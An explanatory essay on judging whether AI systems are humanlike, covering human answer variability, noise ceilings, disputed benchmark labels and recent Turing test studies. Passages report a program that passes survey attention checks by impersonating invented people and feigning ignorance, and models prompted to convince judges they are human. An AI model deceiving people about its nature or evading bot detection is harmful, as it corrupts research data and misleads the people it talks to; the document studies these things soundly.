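# Measuring whether AI behaves like people, given how much people vary

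## What "humanlike" can mean, and how much people vary

A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a computer program that has learned a probability distribution over strings of words from a very large body of text. Given any piece of text, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. The user types a request, called the prompt, and the program builds a reply by drawing from these probabilities one small piece at a time, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A prompt may also contain a persona, which is a description of the person the model should answer as. For example, it might describe a 54-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican, then ask a question about taxes.

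Researchers now have models fill in questionnaires, act as subjects in psychology experiments and stand in for particular individuals. They often report that the results are humanlike, or that a model passes for human. Any such claim needs a human standard, which is hard to set because people disagree with one another and make mistakes, and many give a different answer when asked the same question two weeks later.

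### Humanlike and human-level

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to distinguish "human-like" from "human-level". A system is human-level on a task if it does the task as well as people do. It is humanlike if its whole pattern of answers resembles people's, including the errors, the uncertainty and the spread across a population. A pocket calculator is far past human level at long multiplication but not at all humanlike, because it never makes human mistakes such as forgetting to carry. A program that forgot to carry on the same sums as ten-year-olds, and about as often, would be humanlike but bad at arithmetic.

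Which property matters depends on the task. Copying human mistakes may do harm when a task has a correct answer, such as proving a theorem. Jokes and moral judgements have no correct answer, so scoring a model against one official answer makes little sense as a way to measure how humanlike it is. When Ying and colleagues gave people nine existing AI tests, the participants' answers matched the official ones only about 70% of the time. A model with a perfect score on those tests would therefore be unlike the people who took them.

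### Four standards

Somebody who calls a model humanlike could mean any of four things, and a model can satisfy one of them while failing another badly.

In the oldest sense of the word, a model is humanlike if a judge cannot tell it from a person. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, each in a separate room, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The verdict depends on the judge as much as on the machine. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a sharp judge may reject an intelligent machine because its style gives it away, while a trusting judge may accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist was a two-hundred-line program that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them, yet his secretary wanted to talk to it in private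 and asked him to leave the room.

Distributional fidelity means that simulated answers are distributed like the answers of a human population. If 30% of a population strongly agree with a statement, 45% agree and 25% disagree, then simulated respondents should divide in the same proportions. This can't be judged from a single answer. The population must also be specified, because the answers of American retirees and Dutch students are distributed differently, and one set of simulated answers can't match both.

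Individual fidelity is a stricter standard. It requires the model to answer as a given person does, to the extent that this person is consistent. If Maria answers a question differently every time, nothing can predict her next answer reliably, so it would be unfair to blame a simulation of her for missing it.

The most demanding standard requires a model to make the same errors as people for similar reasons. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, scored 97.5% on one version of a puzzle about a character's mistaken belief. Its score fell to 0% when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it. People also get such puzzles wrong, but presumably seldom just because a preposition changed.

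Lin sorts research claims by the evidence they need, and the ordering fits these standards fairly well. Researchers who use a model as a tool, for instance to label texts, need to do little more than check that the labels are accurate. To claim that its answers parallel those of a human population, they need data from that population and proof that the questionnaire measures the same thing in both. To call the model an account of human thinking, they should also intervene in its inner workings, for example by disabling a part, and see whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. In Lin's view, the common mistake is to make a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

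### Block's objection

Indistinguishability, distributional fidelity and individual fidelity all concern outward behaviour. Block argued that no amount of matching behaviour can establish matching thought. In his example, a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that somebody could type in an hour and in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. The list is finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine looks up the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge replies, the machine looks up the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is over.

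Block's lookup machine replies sensibly to anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He adds that the programmers would probably need to imagine a definite personality to make the replies convincing, and suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine could therefore achieve individual fidelity, imitating one particular person for an hour, without thinking.

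Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of replies would be unimaginably long, but his argument needs only that it is possible in principle. The argument also doesn't commit him to the view that only humanlike processing counts as intelligent. He allows that Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be as intelligent as people, and rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up replies that somebody else composed. He answers the complaint that he has merely redefined "intelligent" with the case of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learns the method stops thinking Jones is a genius, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows performance to mislead. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not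 the nature of its inner processes, reveals that it lacks intelligence.

Even if that reply is right, a questionnaire or a five-minute chat samples a very small part of anyone's behaviour, and agreement there doesn't show that the AI and the person responded for the same reasons. For example, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained image-recognition networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, and several predicted the ratings accurately. One family of networks did this mainly by tracking image quality, which correlates with perceived authenticity. The other successful networks often relied on different regions of the same picture from each other, so they cannot all have been using the cues that people use.

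Easy questions, which any reasonable system would answer the same way as any reasonable person, are little help in judging whether a system is humanlike, so it is more useful to ask questions on which models disagree. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to meet in the world, and compared their choices with those of nine early language models. On pairs drawn at random from Reddit, all nine models tended to favour the same sentence and looked about equally humanlike. On pairs chosen because two models disagreed, six of the nine predicted people's choices clearly less accurately than the agreement among people allowed.

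### Why people's answers vary

Suppose 60% of respondents answer yes to a question. Perhaps 60% are firmly in favour and 40% firmly against, or perhaps all of them are undecided and each would answer yes on six days out of ten. Economists distinguish these two possibilities. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) does so for choices between gambles, where choices in a population can look random because people differ, or because the same person chooses differently when facing the same problem again, for example by mistake or from a liking for randomness. A survey that asks everyone once produces the same data in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the same people again.

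*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) analyses an experiment in which 142 people in Berlin chose between two gambles in each of 91 pairs, with real money at stake. About two weeks later, they faced the same pairs with the order reversed. The average participant changed their choice in slightly more than 29% of the pairs. But the more popular gamble lost its majority in only 4 pairs, and in all four the two gambles had fairly similar average payoffs.

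The same data allow a test of how much of the variety comes from stable differences between people. If there were none, everyone would choose gamble A with the same probability p. A person switches by choosing A and then B, or B and then A, and each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so the expected switching rate is 2p(1 − p). This gives 50% for a pair of gambles that splits the group evenly and 18% for a pair that splits it 90 to 10. The formula has no adjustable parameters, yet it fits the observed rates surprisingly well. The observed rates are systematically lower, however, most of all where the group divides almost evenly. If people have different probabilities of choosing A, the expected rate drops below 2p(1 − p) by twice the variance of those probabilities, so the shortfall measures how much people differ. In this experiment, there are stable differences between people and also a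 large amount of wavering within individuals.

People choose inconsistently even within a single sitting. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed participants 50 pairs of gambles four times over. Any two choices by the same person on the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. The experimenters suspected that shuffling the questions might explain earlier findings of inconsistency, but keeping the order the same for some repetitions made no difference. Participants became more consistent as the session went on, but they relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb rather than moving towards the gambles with the higher average payoff. An earlier experiment by Hey, with a larger version of the same set of gambles, found 89.8% agreement between one round and the next. Consistency therefore depends on the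 questions and the interval between repetitions, and apparently on practice too.

Political opinions can be less stable than choices between gambles. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a study that had interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Party loyalty was far more stable. Answers from 1958 predicted those from 1960 no better than answers from 1956 did, so voters did not seem to be gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people hold firm opinions on a given issue while most of the others answer more or less at random. This account fitted answers about the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power almost perfectly, but fitted answers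 to the other questions less well.

Converse observed that people who had raised a topic themselves in the interview gave much steadier answers to the standard question about it. This is good evidence that unstable answers came partly from the respondents, and not only from vague questions that produced errors in everybody. It does not show that the uninterested respondents had no leanings at all.

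Some answers reflect no opinion because the respondent was not paying attention. In *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, Raynes and Marlar describe an experiment by the polling company Gallup with 6,178 people from online panels that anyone may join. They define careless responders as people who do not read the questions properly and give random, dishonest or inattentive answers. They looked for 20 warning signs, such as answering too fast, and the number of careless responders they found depended almost entirely on the cut-off. Six or more signs appeared in 9.79% of the sample, and two or more in 43.62%. Some of the people flagged were surely honest, since a respondent may have good reason to choose the same option ten times in a row. Removing nearly half of the sample brought the overall results only slightly closer to reliable benchmarks, so the choice of cut-off may not matter much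 for comparisons with a model's overall distribution. It probably matters more for comparisons with individuals, because nothing can predict the answers of somebody who clicks at random. In the gambling experiment, Spicer and colleagues dropped 11 of their 166 participants because they too often failed to pick a gamble that was plainly better.

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, whether it comes with a list of answers, and what was asked before it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives examples from its own polls in the United States. In January 2003, 68% favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, which arguably made it a different question. Two questions in 2005 asked the same thing in different words, but 51% said the law should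 let doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives" and 44% said it should let doctors assist them "in committing suicide". After the 2008 election, 58% chose the economy as the most important issue from a list, but only 35% named it when there was no list. In December 2008, 88% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just rated President Bush, against 78% otherwise.

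Changing the form of a question can even reverse people's preferences. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) discusses a classic case with two gambles, a 19% chance of 23.50 dollars and a 94% chance of 4.75 dollars. Most people choose the likelier win when they see both, but put a higher price on the less likely one. The proposed explanation is that people find the less likely win hard to compare with a certain sum of money, so their price for it moves towards the middle of the possible range. A researcher who compares a model's prices with people's choices would therefore find a disagreement that comes from the change of question, not from the model.

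### Test-retest consistency and the noise ceiling

Test-retest consistency is how closely people's answers match when they are asked the same questions again later. It is usually measured as a percentage for yes-or-no questions and as a correlation for ratings on a scale. It limits how well any simulation can do. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given the randomness in human answers.

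It is tempting to treat the two as the same number, and to suppose that if people's own answers correlate at 0.76 over two weeks, no simulation could do better than 0.76. This is wrong. Let each person's rating consist of a stable part T and a random part E that comes out afresh each time. The first rating is T + E₁ and the second is T + E₂. Assume that the random parts are equally large on average and have no connection with each other or with T. The correlation between the two ratings is then the stable part's share of the total variance:

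r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Now imagine a perfect predictor, whose output for each person is exactly T. Its covariance with either rating is Var(T). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

√Var(T) / √(Var(T) + Var(E)) = √r

With r = 0.76, the ceiling is about 0.87. It is higher than r because comparing two human answers involves random error in both, while comparing a perfect predictor with one human answer involves error only in the human answer.

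If people remember their first answers and repeat them, the errors in the two answers are similar, so both r and the ceiling are too high. If people really change their minds in between, r is too low for judging how well a simulation could have predicted the first answer. Memory was probably a minor problem in the Berlin experiment, since few people could remember their answers to 91 gambles after two weeks.

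The ceiling also depends on what is being predicted. In their study of pictures, Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to predict average ratings, so they split their 25 raters at random into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the two groups' averages and repeated this twenty times. They then corrected for the halved number of raters and took the square root. The best networks reached about 80% of the resulting ceiling. Averages are much steadier than individuals, as the Berlin gamblers showed, so a ceiling for averages lies far above one for individuals. Golan and colleagues were predicting individual choices, and estimated a lower bound for their ceiling by predicting each participant from the others. That measures how far people share their judgements, not how well somebody who knew a participant well could predict that person's choices.

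### A question with a 60/40 split

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60 say yes. Some weeks later, 80 give the same answer and 20 change theirs, ten in each direction, so 60 still say yes. Here is how three ways of predicting the answers compare.

| Prediction | Share of yes answers | People whose answer it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 60 |
| Yes at random, with a 60% chance | 60% | 52 on average |
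| Each person's own answer from the other round | 60% | 80 |

The random model is expected to match 52 people because the probability that a person and the model both answer yes is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that both answer no is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The model that always answers yes has better individual fidelity, since it matches 60 people, but its distributional fidelity is very poor because it makes a divided population unanimous. The random model's distributional fidelity is as good as possible. A model with the right distribution can still match fewer than 52 people. For example, it could give 60 yes answers by assigning yes to all 40 people who answered no and to only 20 of those who answered yes, and it would match only those 20.

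The noise ceiling for individuals is at least 80 here, and how far above 80 depends on how the changes are spread across people. If all 100 people have a fixed leaning and occasionally slip at the same rate, that rate must be about 11% to produce 80% agreement between rounds. A predictor that knew every leaning would then match about 89 people. If instead, as Converse described, 60 people never change and 40 answer by coin toss, 20 of the 40 repeat their answer by luck, and agreement is again 80%. The best possible predictor then matches the 60 and half of the 40, so the ceiling is exactly 80. Two rounds of a single question are not enough to distinguish these populations. A simulation that matched 76 people would be nearly perfect in the second population, only 4 below the ceiling, but about 13 below it in the first.

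In a test of indistinguishability, a judge who sees one answer from either model learns nothing, because people also answer "yes". A judge who sees a hundred answers would quickly identify the unanimous model because its answers never vary. The random model would pass, although it has no information about any of the people whose answers it imitates.

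## Nine AI benchmarks answered by real people

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Most keys give one answer per question, called the label, and a model's score is the share of labels it matches. This format poorly suits a question that splits people 60 to 40. Even benchmark builders who ask several people often keep only the majority's answer.

To see how well such labels represent people, Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine tests. Seven of the tests come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. The other two, BigToM and a task from ToMBench, test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The 117 participants needed no special knowledge. They answered by moving a slider from 1 to 100, for instance from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic", and then rated their confidence on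 a second slider. When a question offered several written answers, participants rated each one, and the highest-rated answer counted as their choice.

| Test | What it asks | Possible answers | Agreement with the label | Ratings per question (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | Which response to a situation is ethical | 2 or 3 | 88% | 10 |
| BigToM | What a character believes or will do | 2 | 82% | 9.5 |
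| Irony identification | Whether a text is ironic | 2 | 73% | 9 |
| Fantasy reasoning | What follows in a world with different rules | 2 | 73% | 7 |
| Dark humor detection | Whether a text is a dark joke | 2 | 73% | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | Whether an action is morally acceptable | 2 | 72% | 11 |
| Social IQA | What people do and why in everyday situations | 3 | 68% | 6 |
| Ambiguous story task | What is going on in an unclear social situation | 4 | 53% | 4 |
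| Social support | Whether a remark is supportive, neutral or unsupportive | 3 | 45% | 11 |

The average of the nine rates is 69.7%. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% on social support as below chance, which they put at 50%. This appears to be a mistake. They counted ratings of 1 to 33 as unsupportive, 34 to 66 as neutral and 67 to 100 as supportive, so random ratings would match the label about a third of the time. People did slightly better than that.

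Some of the disagreement must come from participants who weren't paying attention, but probably not most of it. If everyone who read the simple ethical questions agreed with the labels, about a quarter of the answers would have to be random to bring agreement down to 88%. That much random answering would, by itself, also leave agreement at about 88% on the other five tests with two possible answers, but agreement was only 72% or 73% on four of them.

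### "Nothing wrong with discussing her art"

One remark in the social support test, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is labeled "unsupportive". Participants rated its supportiveness 69.4 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 21.6. If about 11 people rated it, the average number of raters per remark in this test, the standard error of that mean is 21.6/√11, or about 6.5, and the average in a much larger sample could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 84. It is therefore unclear whether people find the remark neutral or mildly supportive, but they evidently don't find it unsupportive.

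The label may have made sense where the remark first appeared. The test adapts a dataset of messages from online communities, and a person who writes "there's nothing wrong with" is often contradicting someone. But the participants saw the sentence alone, as models do. A model earns a point for answering "unsupportive", although most people read the sentence differently.

In the first version of the study, which had 240 participants and a tenth test, fewer than half of the participants chose the label on 80 of the 300 questions (26.67%). A model with a perfect score would have sided with a minority of people on those questions. A model that scored 70%, close to the human average, wouldn't necessarily be humanlike either, because it could have missed questions that almost everyone gets right. To resemble people, it would have to disagree with the labels on the same questions as they do.

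### Disagreement that does not go away

The confidence slider helps distinguish a firmly divided population from an undecided one. For example, "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is labelled "ironic", but participants' ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. On questions that split people this way, many participants on both sides reported high confidence. Ying and colleagues compare this with the photograph of a dress that spread online in 2015. Pooling the viewers' answers would suggest great uncertainty about the dress's colours, even though each viewer was sure of them.

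Other questions had the opposite problem, because a forced choice would have overstated how much people agreed. One question asked what to do about a man who keeps advocating his political views in public. Almost all participants preferred trying to change his views to beating him to death or imprisoning everyone who shares them. But most rated the preferred answer only between 50 and 80, presumably because they weren't sure that changing a stranger's politics is ethical. Another question asked why a woman who fears a robber searches a house. Participants found "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure" all highly likely, but only the second earns a point.

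*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) had already found stable disagreement in people's judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, a standard task for language models. The disagreements often persisted with more ratings and with different amounts of context. If they had been mistakes, further ratings should have converged on one answer. The language models of the time were also uncertain in a different way from people.

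Also in 2019, Peterson and colleagues published the full spread of human labels for the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ying and colleagues report that programs trained on the full spread did better on unfamiliar pictures, and on pictures altered to fool them, than programs trained on majority labels.

### Five recommendations

Ying and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a benchmark for humanlike AI should:

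1. take the reference answers from real people, in samples large enough for the results to replicate;
2. compare the model's spread of answers with the population's spread, using about as many answers from the model as from people;
3. let each person give graded answers and state their uncertainty;
4. start from a psychological theory of the ability in question, and test all its parts;
5. set richer tasks that resemble real life, and keep the ambiguous ones.

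The fourth responds to the habit of testing theory of mind only with stories in which a character doesn't know that an object has moved. A 2020 review counted 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind, and the famous stories are probably in the models' training text. For the fifth, one suggestion is to show the same question with and without a piece of context. This would suit the remark about her art well, since readers might change their ratings once they saw what it was replying to.

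The study itself falls short of the first recommendation. With 11 ratings, a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly could easily show anything from 20% to 80% yes. The ambiguous stories had four ratings each. These ratings are enough to show that many labels are doubtful, because each test's average rests on at least 120 of them, but a model's developer can't use them to determine the right spread of answers to a particular question. Estimating that spread to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 ratings per question, or 27,000 for all 270 questions, which is ten times what Ying and colleagues collected.

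They regard the cost of human data as a serious unsolved problem. That cost depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid online survey-takers 1.25 dollars for a five-minute questionnaire, or 15 dollars an hour. At that rate, if a rating takes half a minute, 27,000 ratings cost about 3,400 dollars before fees, which most laboratories can afford. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 100 ratings each would cost about 125,000 dollars, and that covers only one population. A sensible compromise might be to collect many ratings on a few hundred questions and use the rest of a large benchmark to measure accuracy.

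Ying and colleagues also accept that their recommendations don't apply to every domain, and they exclude protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and research-level mathematics. Some of their own nine tests are borderline cases. A BigToM question about what a character believes generally has a right answer, so some of the 18% of answers that differed from the label were presumably errors. An assistant gains nothing by copying these errors, but a model that stands in for survey respondents should copy them, or its simulated population will make fewer mistakes than real people do.

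Even an assistant may need to account for the mistakes people make, to explain something clearly or anticipate a colleague's error. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others which found that language models overestimate how rational people are. But a system can predict human errors without making them. Researchers could ask it what share of people would call the remark about her art supportive and score its prediction against the human ratings, while still expecting its own answers to be correct.

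### Whether the human answers are human

All of this assumes that the people in the sample answer for themselves. Ying and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and participants can easily paste questions into a chatbot. If many do, the human reference will be partly model output, and models will look more humanlike than they are.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a program can take surveys without human help. The program ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, with an invented age, education and income for each run. It remembered its earlier answers and typed one key at a time, with typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It could also feign ignorance. Personas without a high-school diploma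 named 30% of American state capitals correctly, while those with a postgraduate degree named 95.5%.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that it is much easier for a program to complete a survey from a link than to open accounts on a platform and keep them while the company checks identities, devices and past behaviour. They also distinguish such programs from the more ordinary case of a person asking a chatbot for help. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Still, later measurements mostly support their objection for Prolific, though not for every platform.

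Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey containing twelve AI-detection tests to users of seven platforms and to 211 people in person. The in-person group was essential because more than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, which on any platform would have looked like widespread AI use. Five tests rarely flagged people and often flagged AI programs. The share of respondents who failed at least one of these five was 2.4% in person, 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. An expert who knew all the tests built a program that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

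Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues obtained a similar ranking with the company's own detector. They flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve providers and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood complains that outsiders can't check the detector because they have no access to it. The flagged responses were poor and probably came from old-fashioned scripts, whereas chatbots that the team ran on the same survey beat people on nearly every measure of data quality. Keeping only the most careful-looking answers would therefore not screen out chatbots.

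Tests for autonomous programs may miss people who consult a chatbot. The best evidence on such people comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly, and matched them with those people's 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Although 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. Most of the 408 also used other AI services, which the histories don't show, so the true share of submissions could be higher. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users are probably more likely than others to get this kind of help.

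Much larger figures come from surveys that ask people to write. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though copying text doesn't prove that they used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them did. People have less reason to ask a chatbot about sliders and multiple-choice questions, but they may still do so. Over half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

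Suppose 6% of the answers in the study of nine tests came from a model that always chose the label. True human agreement would then be about 67.8% rather than the measured 69.7%, so the labels would look slightly better than they are. If 41% of answers came from such a model, people who agreed with the labels 70% of the time would appear to agree 82% of the time. This would hide much of the human disagreement, and a model with a perfect score would look far more like people than it is.

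Removing suspect respondents can bias the comparison in the other direction. If a researcher drops everyone whose answers resemble a chatbot's, the remaining people will differ from chatbots because of how they were selected. The best single test that Zhang and colleagues found avoids this because it uses typing speed, typing rhythm and pasting patterns, and ignores what the respondent thinks. Mercer (2026) concludes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that no one method is enough to deal with fake respondents in general. The obvious precaution for a new benchmark is to ask some people the same questions in person and check whether the online answers are spread in the same way.

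## The Turing test: GPT-4.5 against a human witness

In a Turing test, a live person serves as the human reference by answering the same judge at the same time as the machine. Turing's original version also had a second human comparison, which most later tests leave out. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. If the interrogator asks about hair, the man may invent strands nine inches long. The woman can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same.

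A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The standard is the success rate of a human impostor. If men fool interrogators in 30% of games, a machine that also fools them in 30% has done as well as a man, although interrogators catch it most of the time. The game tests whether a machine can pretend as well as a person, and Turing expected a good pretender to copy human weaknesses too. In one of his sample dialogues, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets an answer that is 100 too low. Turing argued that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

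Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In 2014 the University of Reading used this figure when it announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, object that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a pass mark. They add that the persona may have made the jury more forgiving of the chatbot's poor conversation.

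### Five minutes with two witnesses

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran the most prominent recent test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, May 2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) and 158 people through Prolific. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to chat with two witnesses, a person and an AI system, who both tried to seem human. Participants played four games as interrogator and four as witness. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the witness who seemed human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

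Jones and Bergen tested two models that were current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, they included OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. The basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included information a human witness would have, such as the rules of the game and recent news. A longer prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This persona and the two newer models had done best in an exploratory trial of five prompts and seven models.

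The table gives each system's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human.

| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
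| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted exactly fifteen minutes. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa-3.1 won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

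Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 all pass the Turing test when given the persona. The press repeated this in stronger form. For example, Rao (2026) opened an article in *The Week*, *AI has passed the Turing test*, by telling readers that an AI system can now convince them it is human. The experiment supports the claim that interrogators in a short chat can't reliably pick out the human when these models play the persona. That doesn't establish that the models match people, which the results for LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-4.5 leave in doubt for different reasons.

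### Passing by a null result

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate that random guessing would produce. "Significantly below" means that guessing would rarely produce a win rate that low. A model can therefore pass because interrogators can't distinguish it from people, or because the study had too few games to show that they can.

LLaMa-3.1's result with the students is a good example. It won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%. The 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true win rates that fit this result, is

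0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108)

or about 36% to 55%. If the true rate were 36%, students would identify the human in nearly two games out of three. If it were 55%, they would choose the model more often than the person. The data fit both. Even if the true rate were 40%, an experiment with 108 games would miss the difference from 50% about a third of the time.

This rule makes it easier to pass in a small experiment. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games on Prolific (42%). That was not significantly below 50%, so Jones and Bergen describe it as indistinguishable from people in that group. It would have failed with the same win rate over about 110 games. They don't claim that GPT-4.5 passes without a persona, but only because the students, the second group of judges, identified it easily.

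Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and use ELIZA as a safeguard. Interrogators identified the human in 77% of games against ELIZA, so they weren't all guessing. The test can therefore detect a very large difference, but ELIZA is so crude that its failure is little evidence that the test could detect a small one. It would be better to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough games to rule out anything larger. If a win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equal, a model that won exactly half its games would need about 384 games for its 95% interval to fit within those limits. No AI witness in the five-minute studies played more than 254.

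Combining the two groups doesn't solve this. UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes LLaMa-3.1's overall 56% as statistically indistinguishable from the people it competed with. But this figure combines 45% among students with 65% on Prolific, and the gap between them is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The Prolific interrogators clearly preferred the model to the real person, and LLaMa-3.1 looks equal to people overall partly because the students leaned the other way.

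### Scoring above 50%

GPT-4.5's 73% has a different problem, which is that it implies the two kinds of witness differed. If they had been alike, the interrogators' verdicts would have been right about half the time. Instead, reversing every verdict would have identified the real human in 73% of games. The interrogators were responding to a real difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

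Jones and Bergen discuss this objection, arguing that a Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or differs from the interrogator's idea of an AI, and that real people also vary in this. If the same two people competed many times, one might win well over half the games because of their personality or way of writing. So an AI system might seem more human than most people do, just as it might write better poems.

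This is a sensible account of the result, but it changes the claim. Seeming more human than most people is an unusual ability, so a witness who has it differs from the average person. If two people drawn at random from the same population played against each other, each would win half the time on average, whatever the interrogators expected of a human. GPT-4.5 plays the same character in every game, so its 73% win rate resembles that of one person who is unusually good at seeming human and plays every game.

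Turing's own criterion was whether the machine deceives as often as a man does, so a machine that deceives more often does better. By that standard, a 73% win rate would be a comfortable pass unless men do very well at the original game. But the same rate is evidence against the model's distributional fidelity.

A score of 50% means a tie only when the judge compares two witnesses directly. In Jones and Bergen's earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2024), interrogators talked to one witness at a time and decided whether it was human. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games and real people to be human in only 66%, so GPT-4 fell about 16 points short of the human rate.

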